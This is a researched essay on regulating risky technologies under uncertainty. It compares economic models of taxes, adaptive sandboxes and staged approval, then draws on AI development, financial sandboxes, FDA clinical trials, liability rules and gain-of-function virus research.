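Companies adopt too early because they count only part of the damage, and a tax that differs by sector can correct this completely. In the slower-growth example, if the damage in a sector would be three times its output and the company counts half of it, the right tax starts at about 54% of the sector's output and falls to about 23% after 20 years without a disaster. The regulator can follow this path because it always holds the same beliefs as the company.

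A single tax for all sectors often can't restore the best outcome, because the companies with the least to lose still adopt the technology first. A social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so it would adopt early even though society would want it to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date can be better than having no rules. Combining such a ban with a single tax generally works better than either alone.

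### Learning that requires use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so it can wait for information. Joshua Gans (not the Gan of the race model) questions this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which compares learning in a laboratory with learning from actual use. Laboratory tests may work well for a drug, but they may not reveal how a social media algorithm will change people's behaviour once millions use it.

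His model has two periods. Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 5. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society learns from use, its chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of full use it allows. If it learns in a laboratory, the chance is one half regardless of use. The table shows how much use society should allow in the first period.

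| How society learns | Can it reverse adoption? | 15% chance of harm | 22% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 73% | 44% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

With a 22% chance of harm, adoption in the first period isn't worth the risk on its own. But if society can learn only from use and can reverse adoption, it should adopt anyway to find out whether adoption will be worthwhile in the second period. If it can't reverse adoption, it should experiment on a smaller scale. With a 15% chance of harm, irreversibility also leads an optimistic society to adopt slightly less.

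If society can reduce the damage when harm appears, perhaps by strengthening its cyber defences, using the technology becomes less dangerous, but learning also becomes less valuable. In related work, Gans finds that liability after the fact outperforms prior restrictions in many scenarios.

### Which assumption does the work

The three theories recommend different policies mainly because they make different assumptions about learning.

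| Work | Conclusion | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt slowly | Information arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and some adoption is irreversible |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Sector-specific taxes are enough | The regulator shares the companies' beliefs and knows the damage in each sector |
| Gans | Adopt sooner in order to learn | Information arrives only through use, and society can reverse adoption or doubts the technology enough that it would otherwise not start |
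| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A tax can allow unbounded losses | A bolder developer learns in private, its choices are irreversible, and the regulator plans for the worst case |

Acemoglu and Lensman argue for caution because waiting may avoid an irreversible mistake. They assume a risk-neutral planner, so their argument doesn't require society to dislike risk. Gans argues for faster adoption, but he studies what a planner acting for society should do and focuses mostly on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument would not justify leaving the decision to a developer that ignores part of the harm, and it is much weaker when the first clear evidence of danger could be a catastrophe.

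As in Gans's model, Koh and Sanguanmoo's developer learns by developing the technology further. But the regulator can't tell whether a developer that wants to continue has strong evidence of safety or only weak optimism. If the regulator could observe the developer's evidence, it could adjust the tax as beliefs changed, which would remove much of the case against a tax.

### Is the worst case a good guide to policy?

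A regulator that always planned for the worst case would approve almost nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that the worst case is often a poor guide to policy but argue that risky technologies are an exception. Weak optimism can arise naturally when harms are rare and extreme, as with a pandemic from a laboratory, a financial crash caused by new products or an AI system that escapes control. They also point to AI scientists who warn about powerful systems but continue to build them. This is weak evidence, because the scientists might do the same because of a race or a large personal stake.

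Real warning signs are also unlikely to arrive at exactly the rate that keeps a developer barely willing to continue. Some dangerous technologies give clear warnings early. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic monitors its models continuously so that nothing takes it by surprise. If such monitoring reliably finds danger before it causes harm, learning will protect society much better than in the worst case.

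Koh and Sanguanmoo also reply that a regulator can want a hard limit without focusing on the worst case. They consider a regulator that maximises its average result but is very uncertain about how the developer learns and how willing it is to take risks. As higher levels become possible, this regulator's best policy also includes a limit, provided it gives some weight to cases in which losses are unbounded. That limit might be much higher than the one that protects against the worst case.

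In the running example, suppose the developer has γ = 1.4 and the highest possible level is 5. The developer will either discover at the outset whether the technology is safe or learn through weak optimism. The regulator can impose no limit or set one at 1.10, the level at which society would stop at the initial belief of 90%. The table again gives the sure consumption that society would find equally good.

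| Policy | Developer discovers the truth at the outset | Weak optimism |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.4 | 0.17 |
| Limit at 1.10 | 2.5 | 1.67 |

The limit is the better policy if the chance of weak optimism is above about 5%, or above about 1% if levels up to 10 are possible. For a developer with γ = 1.6 and a highest level of 5, the chance must be above about 16%. A regulator can therefore have good reason to impose a limit even if it thinks the worst case is unlikely, but the reason is weaker when the developer is almost as cautious as society.

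A fixed limit also loses a lot of value when the developer's private evidence is good. In the table, it reduces the value of a well-understood technology from 9.4 to 2.5. A regulator that could gather its own reliable evidence would lose less, because it could raise the limit when that evidence showed the technology was safe.

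## When does a limit that moves with the evidence work better?

A regulator that keeps learning can move its limit as the evidence changes, a rule Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive sandbox. The developer pays no tax on work up to the limit and cannot pay to exceed it. The limit rises when the evidence becomes more favorable, allowing the developer to continue, and falls when the evidence becomes less favorable. A developer that has already passed the new limit must then stop where it is, because the technology's level cannot come down.

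### Setting the limit

The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. It therefore doesn't need to know how risk-averse the developer is or what the developer has learned privately.

In the running example, where society has γ = 2, a regulator that is 90% sure of safety and expects to learn nothing more sets the limit at 1.10. It would raise the limit to 1.47 if independent tests made it 95% sure, and to 2.30 if they made it 99% sure. If bad results left it only 80% sure, it would want to stop at 0.69.

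A regulator that expects to learn from further development should allow somewhat more than this. Suppose the highest possible level is 5, and a test that can only be run once development reaches 1.5 would show whether the technology is safe. Stopping at 1.10 is as good for society as a guaranteed consumption of 1.67. Going to 1.5, running the test and then either stopping or developing the technology fully is as good as a guaranteed 2.20. Society would accept going as high as about 1.78 to reach such a test.

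### Why the guarantee holds

According to Theorem 1, no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive sandbox, whatever the developer learns and however much less risk-averse it is than society.

The first step of the proof is to find the most that any rule could guarantee. The developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the best any combination of taxes, subsidies and limits can do is make the developer stop where the regulator would have. So no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the project itself. In the running example, if the regulator learns nothing new, this maximum is a sure consumption of 1.67.

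The second part of the proof shows that the sandbox never does worse than this. Suppose the developer has γ = 1.4 and decides to stop at level 0.5, well inside the limit. If it expects no more news, it must think the technology is at most 60% likely to be safe. A society with the same belief would have stopped by 0.2, so it would also want to stop now. There is no tax inside the limit, so the regulator can be sure that the developer stopped because of the risk and not to avoid the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for any way of learning, the more cautious party would want to stop whenever the bolder party does.

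Suppose the developer reaches the limit of 1.10 and asks to go on to level 2. It will want to do this if it is at least 83% sure that level 2 is safe, whereas society would need to be 98% sure. A developer with excellent evidence would make the same request as one that is only weakly optimistic, and the regulator can't tell them apart. The regulator therefore keeps the limit, and society gets the same outcome as if the regulator had run the project itself.

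The developer's private knowledge can therefore help society but never hurt it. A developer that privately learns bad news will stop some dangerous projects early, while good news doesn't change what it does until the regulator finds its own evidence.

### Why subsidies inside the limit do worse

Other rules offer the same guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that each of them has a hard limit in the same place and never makes the developer owe more for reaching the limit than for stopping earlier. A tax on each step breaks the second condition and could lead the developer to abandon a technology that society wants. A subsidy for each step satisfies it and may appeal to governments that want to encourage innovation.

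A subsidy makes the developer respond less to bad news. Suppose the developer with γ = 1.4 has reached level 0.5 when its private tests suggest that the technology is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Without a subsidy, it stops, and society is as well off as it would be with a certain consumption of 0.89. Now suppose the government gives it a subsidy worth 0.5 units of utility per level, half of what the first step would be worth if the technology were certainly safe. The developer then continues to level 1.10, and the equivalent consumption for society falls to 0.60.

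Theorem 2 generalises this example. It compares the sandbox with every other rule that gives the best guarantee and doesn't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalising further work. Whatever the developer learns and prefers, society does at least as well under the sandbox as under any of these rules, and sometimes better. A tax outside this group can still do better than the sandbox when the regulator knows enough to design it.

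### Why the regulator has no reason to change the rule

A developer that expects the regulator to give in later may stop early and offer to continue only in return for money, or push ahead and count on an extension. According to Theorem 3, the regulator has no reason to give in to either tactic. A developer that stops early has evidence that would make society want to stop too, so the regulator gains nothing by paying it to continue. A developer that reaches the limit may be only weakly optimistic, so the original reason for the limit still applies.

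Halfway to the limit, a regulator using a subsidy would do better to cancel the remaining payments, because developers with bad news would then stop. Developers could foresee this and would not rely on the subsidy. If the technology advances in a finite number of steps, the adaptive sandbox is the only rule that both provides the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to revise it.

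The theorem assumes that the regulator continues to want what society wants, so it does not cover a minister who raises the limit because the developer is a large employer or an election is near.

### When the dispute is about beliefs

The developer and the regulator in this theory start out with the same beliefs. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) instead study a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its product will do to outsiders. Neither side changes its mind because of the other's opinion, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

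Suppose an AI service has a million potential users and earns the developer $10 from each. Society thinks there is a 20% chance that the service does $100 of harm to outsiders per user, while the developer puts the chance at 5%. If the regulator bills the developer for whatever harm occurs, the developer still relies on its own, more optimistic estimate, so it expects to pay $5 per user and keep $5. It therefore releases the service to everyone, even though society expects a net loss of $10 per user.

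The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm that society expects, $20 per user, which would prevent the launch. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that such taxes can lead to too much testing. An optimistic developer expects test results to reassure the regulator and reduce the tax it pays later, so it values the test more than society does and may run it on too many people.

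The proposed solution has two stages. The regulator first approves the product or requires a limited test, choosing how many people take part. After seeing the test results, it allows a full release or withdraws the product. In the example, suppose a test on 10,000 people would show whether the service is harmful. Society expects to lose $100,000 during the test, but there is an 80% chance that the test will lead to a launch worth $10 million, so it is well worth running.

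Guerreiro and colleagues show that this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society, which is a stronger result than a worst-case guarantee. The proof relies on stronger assumptions, namely that everyone sees the test results and that the regulator can withdraw the product afterwards. They also judge outcomes by society's beliefs, so if the public's fears were mistaken and the developer was right, the policy would still be based on those fears.

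Under both theories, the regulator should limit quantity and relax the limit when its evidence is good. The theories differ most on how large the first step should be. A test on many users risks little if the release is easy to reverse, but even a small test may do lasting harm if the release is irreversible.

### Can a regulator get developers to reveal what they know?

Much of the problem comes from private information, so a regulator might look for a way to make developers disclose it. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a newspaper article from March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer writes that a regulator often can't observe a developer's costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the developer takes advantage of this. He reports that legal exposure led companies he works with to abandon hiring algorithms that chose more meritocratically than people did. He wants rules that would get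 companies to reveal what they know.

When a regulator can't tell which firms are more dangerous, a standard approach is to offer a menu of rules and let each firm choose. Suppose an AI company can either pay $5 million a year for inspections or go without them and pay $200 million if it causes a serious incident. A company with a 1% chance of an incident each year expects to pay $2 million a year without inspections, so it goes without them. A company with a 10% chance expects to pay $20 million, so it chooses inspections. The regulator ends up inspecting the more dangerous company without having to identify it first.

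The menu fails if the dangerous company couldn't pay the penalty. With only $20 million in assets, it would expect to lose at most $2 million, so it would choose to go without inspections. The menu also works only if companies know how risky they are, and *WSJ Opinion*, a blog post about Fryer's article, mentions start-ups that are still learning how their own systems behave. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by Callander and Li in which more competition between well-informed firms makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information.

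Koh and Sanguanmoo find that asking developers for reports cannot improve the worst-case guarantee, even if the rule uses the answers in elaborate ways. In the worst case under the sandbox, the developer knows no more than the regulator and so has nothing to report. Randomizing the rule doesn't help either.

Menus can still be useful in ordinary cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a developer that learns everything it will know before it starts, and a regulator that knows the developer's preferences. A tax that varies with the level can then make the developer choose exactly what society would choose with the same information. Such a tax is a menu of levels and prices, and the developer reveals its belief by choosing from it. For the developer with γ = 1.4, the marginal tax would be about 0.29 units per level at level 0.55, 0.42 at 1.10 and 0.37 at 2.30. A developer that was 75% sure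 of safety would stop at 0.55, one that was 90% sure at 1.10, and one that was 99% sure at 2.30.

A sandbox would do worse here, because it would stop the well-informed developer at 1.10. If evidence arrives gradually, a tax can still match society's choice in some cases, but only if the regulator knows how the evidence arrives. The argument for a hard limit is therefore strongest when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how bold it is, which is probably the case for a new kind of AI system.

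### What happened in finance

Financial regulators have used rules called "sandboxes" the longest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed its sandbox in 2015 and opened it the following year. Firms could try new products on real customers for six months without facing all the usual rules, and then had to seek approval for a wider release. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had some kind of financial sandbox, according to Koh and Sanguanmoo.

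In these schemes, Britain, Australia and Japan restrict how long a firm may test, while Britain and Switzerland restrict the number of customers or the volume of deposits. Nearly all jurisdictions exclude some products altogether. Singapore, for example, keeps cryptocurrency exchanges out of its sandbox. A firm that wants to grow beyond its limit must convince the regulator, with evidence, that customers benefit. Guerreiro and colleagues see the same approach in pilot programmes for self-driving vehicles in the United States and Germany, which allow testing only in certain areas and conditions.

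The British scheme seems to have helped new financial technology firms raise money. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate by Cornelli and colleagues that it led these firms to raise 15% more capital. This should reassure people who worry that regulation drives investors away. But investors care about profits, so their investment is only weak evidence that the products were good for customers.

The legal scholar Hilary Allen reviewed the first ten years of sandboxes and judged them much less favourably. As Koh and Sanguanmoo report, she concluded that regulators had become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the firms they selected, and that sandboxes had helped spread harmful products such as predatory loans. The extra capital is compatible with her criticism, since investors may have treated a place in the sandbox as an official endorsement.

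Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret the sponsorship as a subsidy inside the limit, which makes a firm respond less to bad news. On this view, a regulator could fix the problem by removing the subsidy. But a regulator that has publicly chosen a firm may be reluctant to admit that the firm's product is harmful. It would then raise the limit too readily, even if it paid no subsidy. To prevent this, one agency could run the sandbox while another, with no stake in its success, decided when to raise the limit.

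It also matters which rules are waived. Exempting a firm from a slow approval process removes a cost that has little to do with how dangerous its product is. But if the firm no longer had to compensate its customers, it would lose less by continuing after bad news, so that exemption would act much more like a subsidy for risk.

Finance is also a fairly easy test for sandboxes. A bad loan scheme harms a few thousand customers, who notice and complain, and the regulator can close it. The record of sandboxes in finance is therefore weak evidence of how well they would work for a technology whose first visible failure could be a catastrophe.

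### Where the assumptions may fail

An adaptive sandbox works better than a fixed quota only if the regulator learns, because otherwise the limit never moves. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish technologies that scientists can readily test, such as drugs, from opaque ones, for which nobody knows how much the next experiment will reveal. They put much of AI in the second group and suggest that regulators of such technologies invest in producing their own evidence.

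The evidence must also be hard for the developer to manipulate. In the model, the developer does not control the source of the regulator's information. A real firm that wants a higher limit may choose which tests to run and which results to submit. Suppose it runs ten tests, two of which go badly, and submits only the other eight. If the regulator assumes these are all the results, it will raise the limit too far, and the guarantee will no longer hold. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring firms to register tests in advance or by running the tests itself.

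When a company can withdraw a product, as with most online services, the irreversibility assumption fails and the sandbox as defined is too strict. The sandbox can halt a technology but never requires the developer to scale it back, so the two-stage policy suits such products better. An AI developer may face both situations, since it can shut down a hosted chatbot but can't recall published model weights.

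In the model, the developer also cannot move to another country, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination for later work. In the running example, the developer with γ = 1.4 values the sandbox at home as much as a sure consumption of 2.2, and going to 2.75 in a country without limits as much as 3.6. It will therefore move unless moving reduces its consumption by about 40%. If the technology's benefits and harms still reach the home country, society there ends up with the equivalent of 0.62, less than it would have with no technology.

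If the developer can move abroad, a looser limit might be better. When moving would reduce the developer's consumption by 20%, a limit of about 1.68 is just loose enough to keep it at home. Society is then as well off as it would be with a guaranteed 1.42, compared with 1.67 if the developer couldn't leave. But to find that limit, the regulator has to know how risk-averse the developer is and how easily it can move. Not needing to know such things was the sandbox's main practical advantage. An agreement between the two countries on a common limit would restore that advantage.

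### A limit that has to meet a deadline

A regulator may be unable to wait for evidence if a foreign rival is catching up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem for a single laboratory during a takeoff period, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. The regulator promises to cap the chance of catastrophe in any month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

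Without safety research, the most advanced system at the end of the takeoff period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. In Gan's standard case, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 30. The ceiling and the deadline can therefore be compatible, but no rule can meet both if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the standard case.

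If safety research is less productive than expected, the regulator must choose between a longer delay and more danger. A ceiling on danger lengthens the delay from 12 months in the standard case to 25 months if research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under a rule that fixes how the laboratory divides its computing power, the arrival dates stay the same however productive the research is, but the danger varies. One such rule reserves at least 25% of computing power for safety and most of the rest for customers, which slows development by a year. If the safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer operating dangerous systems.

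One policy fulfills both promises in a wide range of cases. The laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the standard case. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the standard case at full speed. But customers receive nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the service.

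Customers would lose much less to safety measures if the regulator knew more about how productive safety research is. If it could establish that this research is at least as productive as in the standard case, a pause of 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose about 4% over five years. A programme to measure whether safety research works could therefore be very valuable, even if it didn't make any system safer itself.

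Any rule that waits for evidence could take effect too late in this scenario. At full speed, the danger passes the ceiling in the fourteenth month, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A regulator that reviewed its limit twice a year could miss most of that danger. Gan's figures follow the AI Futures Project's worked example and are illustrations, not estimates. He also assumes the laboratory obeys the rules.

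### What should an AI limit measure?

In the theory, the regulator can observe a technology's level as a single number. No such number exists for AI, so a regulator has to choose something else to measure. Developers will have a reason to keep that measure low while the danger rises. The table compares five possible measures.

| Limit on | What the regulator must observe | How a developer might get round it |
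|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How much the developer uses, and for what | Use more efficient methods, divide the work between companies or countries, or relabel its purpose |
| Users | How many people or firms have access | Sell through intermediaries, or use the system internally |
| Autonomy | What the system may do without human approval | Split a long task into short ones, or let customers add tools |
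| Pace | When each advance occurs | Hold back results and release them together |
| Estimated danger | The probability of serious harm | Influence the tests or choose favourable assessors |

Computing power is the easiest to monitor. Advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, and Gan cites research suggesting that regulators can detect their use and distinguish training from serving customers. But computing power is an input, and as methods improve, a developer can build a more dangerous system with the same number of chips. A fixed limit therefore becomes looser each year, even without evidence that this is safe, and the regulator would have to lower it regularly to keep it equally strict. The regulator may also struggle to separate safety research from work that makes systems more capable, since the same experiment can serve both purposes.

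A limit on the number of users resembles the financial sandboxes and works best for harms that grow with the number of customers, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It does little about a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory. A developer could respect a limit of zero users and still run thousands of copies of the system to speed up its own research. One business customer may also give millions of people access to a system, so the regulator has to decide who counts as a user.

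Autonomy is closer to what people fear about AI agents, but it has no agreed unit. A regulator could limit how long a system works without a human check, or forbid it to spend money or change other software. Each restriction is clear by itself, but a customer could connect several restricted systems so that together they do what none may do alone. A human who approves hundreds of requests an hour also provides little control.

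A limit on pace leaves time for safety knowledge to build up. Gan cites a later result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the possible ways of learning about a technology's dangers. But chips and ideas can accumulate while the limit holds. In Gan's scenario, even a 12-month pause in which nothing is learned lowers the risk if it comes at the beginning, because the laboratory later has more computing power and passes through the dangerous stages faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13. If very rapid progress is more dangerous than Gan assumes, the early pause could also raise the risk.

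The regulator ultimately wants to limit estimated danger. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading company at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging whether companies comply. This limit would adjust automatically as methods and safeguards improve. It is also the hardest to enforce, because one assessor may reasonably estimate the risk at 0.5% and another at 5%, and no ordinary record of accidents can show which is right. A company that could choose its own assessor would prefer the one with the lower estimate.

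A regulator can combine measures so that a developer that evades one limit still faces another. For example, it might let a highly autonomous system serve a few hundred supervised users and a more restricted one serve millions. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a combined limit gives the best guarantee when a technology has several dimensions, but only for a regulator that has stopped learning. How the limit should move with new evidence remains an open question.

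## How has biotechnology regulation dealt with the same problem?

Drug regulators have spent decades deciding how far a company may take a product that could turn out to be harmful. A bad drug injures the people who take it, so a small trial can reveal the danger before millions of others take it. Governments that oversee research on dangerous viruses lack this advantage, because an engineered virus that escapes could spread around the world before anyone has measured how dangerous it is.

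### Clinical trials as a limit that widens

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it on people in stages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets more people take the drug as the evidence improves.

| Stage | People who take the drug | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | About 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects? |
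| Phase 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or the existing treatment? |
| After approval | Anyone with a prescription | Does it cause rare or slow harms? |

The company can end a drug trial at any time, and participants can leave at any time. The hospital's ethics board can suspend the trial, and the FDA can put it on hold. In most large trials, a committee of outside experts also reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. After approval, the company can withdraw the drug or the FDA can order it off the market.

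Phased trials are much like the adaptive sandbox, since the company pays no tax on each participant and can't pay to enter the next phase. But the company produces most of the evidence, so it could report only the good results. Regulators limit this by making it register the trial and state in advance what it will measure and how it will analyse the data.

A trial can still miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular reaction, we can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. A reaction that kills 1 in 20,000 would have an 86% chance of not appearing in the trial, and would kill 500 people if ten million took the drug. Regulators therefore allow the last increase in the limit, which is by far the largest, with some of the risk still unknown.

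### Approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one

A regulator can err by approving a drug that is useless or harmful (a Type I error) or by rejecting one that would have helped (a Type II error). By convention, a trial result must be good enough that a useless drug would match it by chance at most 2.5% of the time. With a stricter threshold, regulators approve fewer useless drugs but reject more good ones, unless companies pay for larger trials.

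Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the threshold that minimises the expected harm from both errors, which they estimate from data on the burden of each disease in the United States. In the 2015 working paper of the same name, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, was 27.9%, about eleven times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%. The FDA's rule was therefore too cautious for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

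Suppose companies test 100 drugs, half of them good and half useless, in trials that would detect 80% of the good ones at the usual 2.5% threshold. At that threshold, the regulator approves about one useless drug and rejects ten good ones. At 27.9%, it approves about 14 useless drugs and rejects fewer than one good one. The looser threshold is better if rejecting a good drug is at least 1.4 times as bad as approving a useless one. That seems very likely when patients will otherwise die within months, and much less likely when they could live for years without treatment.

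But a looser threshold that suits the drugs companies test now could be too loose once companies respond to it. If more than a quarter of useless drugs were approved, testing many more long shots would be profitable. Suppose only 10 of the 100 drugs were good. At 27.9%, the regulator would approve about 25 of the 90 useless drugs along with the 10 good ones, so most approvals would be mistakes.

The case for thresholds that vary by disease is still strong, because a dying patient has much less to lose than a healthy one. Dying patients also bear the risk themselves, and may want to take more of it than the regulator allows. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) finds that a regulator that expects to be judged in hindsight limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information.

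The FDA has moved a little towards weighing evidence the way Isakov and colleagues recommend. Its draft guidance covers using Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, as the main way to judge whether a drug is safe and effective. But *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach the draft gives is still to calibrate a trial to its Type I error rate.

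### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

The need for FDA approval restrains a drug company, as does the risk of withdrawal orders and lawsuits. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model how these three instruments work together. In their model, a company first pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. It can give up, keep testing or launch the product. After the launch, people continue to learn from the product's use, and the company or the regulator can take it off the market.

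Suppose a safe product is worth $10 million a year to society and a dangerous one costs society $20 million a year, while the company earns $4 million a year from either. Without regulation, the company launches at once and never withdraws. If a court makes the company pay for all the harm, it gains $4 million a year from a safe product and loses $20 million a year from a dangerous one. Leaving aside the value of further learning, the company will keep selling the product only if it is at least 83% sure the product is safe, whereas society would want it to continue at anything above 67%. Full liability makes the company too cautious because most of a safe product's benefit goes to other people.

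A smaller penalty of $12 million a year would make the company withdraw a product exactly when society wanted, because its gain of $4 million or loss of $8 million would be 40% of society's in each case. But the company would still pay the whole cost of testing for 40% of the benefit, so it would give up on some promising products too soon. It would also launch others too early, because knowing whether a product is safe is worth less to the company than to society.

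When the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, the best use of liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If those benefits are small, the company is too eager to keep testing doubtful products, and liability discourages this. If they are large, the company is likely to give up too early, so Henry and colleagues would drop liability altogether and make the standards for approval and withdrawal more lenient to keep research profitable.

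They find roughly this pattern in practice. Ordinary consumer products need little approval before sale, but their makers face substantial liability. Drugs must go through long trials, and few lawsuits over them succeed. It takes an average of twelve years for a drug to get from the first laboratory tests to approval. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when a vaccine would benefit almost everyone, several governments shielded manufacturers from liability. American courts have been less consistent. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval protects makers of medical devices from some lawsuits, but held in 2009 that it does not protect drug makers in the same way.

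Aircraft regulation falls in between, combining liability with a rather lenient approval process. One manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. Two of these planes then crashed, so regulators' current leniency is poor evidence that approval should be lenient.

The model suits drugs because their harms usually build up gradually and a regulator can withdraw a drug. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, withdrawal comes too late, so lenient approval is much more dangerous. The model also assumes that the company has no private test results.

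### Scientists who don't work for profit

In 2012, research groups published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu, which is often fatal in humans, able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters of such gain-of-function research argued that it would help scientists watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent, or that someone could use the published methods to make a weapon.

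The scientists had no product to sell, but a preference wedge can arise without one. A scientist who succeeds in such an experiment gains a paper in a leading journal, credit for being first and a better chance at the next grant. If the virus escapes, she is one of eight billion people at risk, and neither she nor her university could pay for the damage a pandemic would do. She may also keep little of the benefit if her work leads to a vaccine. But she gets the paper whether or not the work helps anyone, so she can gain a lot from research that does little for society. Because the credit goes to whoever publishes first, she is also racing other scientists.

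Her funders may not correct this. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) says that grant reviewers mainly compare a project's scientific merit with its direct cost. If two equally promising projects each cost $1 million, but one also imposes $5 million of expected harm on the public, they look equally good to reviewers. An earlier version, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), calls this an implicit subsidy for risky research. Journals are a weak check too. In a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals, none reported refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

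Outsiders can bear the losses from a laboratory accident. In 2007, poorly maintained drains at the Pirbright laboratory site in England let foot-and-mouth disease escape and infect livestock. Prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so they couldn't seek damages. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers faced higher prices.

Scientists do have other reasons to be careful. They work close to the virus themselves, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that a scientist involved in a serious accident would suffer enough personally to deter recklessness, even if insurance covered the damages. This is plausible if investigators can trace the accident to her laboratory, but less so if the outbreak's origin remains in dispute or if a terrorist uses her paper ten years later.

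### What would an accident cost?

Farquhar and colleagues propose adding the expected harm to the cost of a grant. They would either make the laboratory strictly liable for accidents and require it to buy insurance, or have a public body estimate the risk and charge the laboratory for it. Reviewers would then fund a risky project only if its merits justified the full price. Nobody would need to quantify the benefits of research, which is useful because they are hard to quantify. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which the American government commissioned to study gain-of-function research, estimated the accident risk quantitatively but described the benefits only qualitatively.

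Farquhar and colleagues don't calculate a price, but their method is simple to apply. The inputs in the table are made up for illustration. In each case, a pandemic would kill ten million people, and the public body values each life at $1 million.

| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the virus escapes in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
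| Chance that an escape starts a pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected deaths per year of work | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Annual charge | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |

At the low estimate, the charge would double the cost of a project with a $1 million annual budget, and an important experiment might still be worth that. At the middle estimate, almost no one would fund the project, and at the high estimate, the charge would amount to a ban. Changing two inputs by a factor of ten in either direction is enough to make an acceptable experiment indefensible.

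Experts could easily disagree by that much. Records of what laboratories do and how often they fail are incomplete. Safety equipment has improved over the decades, but countries whose regulators have little experience of biosafety are also building new laboratories. Nobody can ethically test whether a modified virus would spread among people, and results from ferrets may not apply to humans. People also disagree about the value of a life, and using the figure of more than $10 million that American agencies apply to their own citizens would raise every charge at least tenfold. These estimates exclude the risks from deliberate misuse, which are even harder to estimate and which Gryphon judged to be at least as large as those from accidents.

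Farquhar and colleagues reply that an uncertain number is better than a hidden one, because people can argue about each part of it. Insurers already price terrorism risk, which is also hard to predict. A laboratory that paid for its risk would also have a reason to reduce it. At the middle estimate, a weakened strain ten times less likely to start a pandemic would save $90 million a year. This is a good argument for making the estimate, though a regulator might hesitate to approve a project based on the lowest one.

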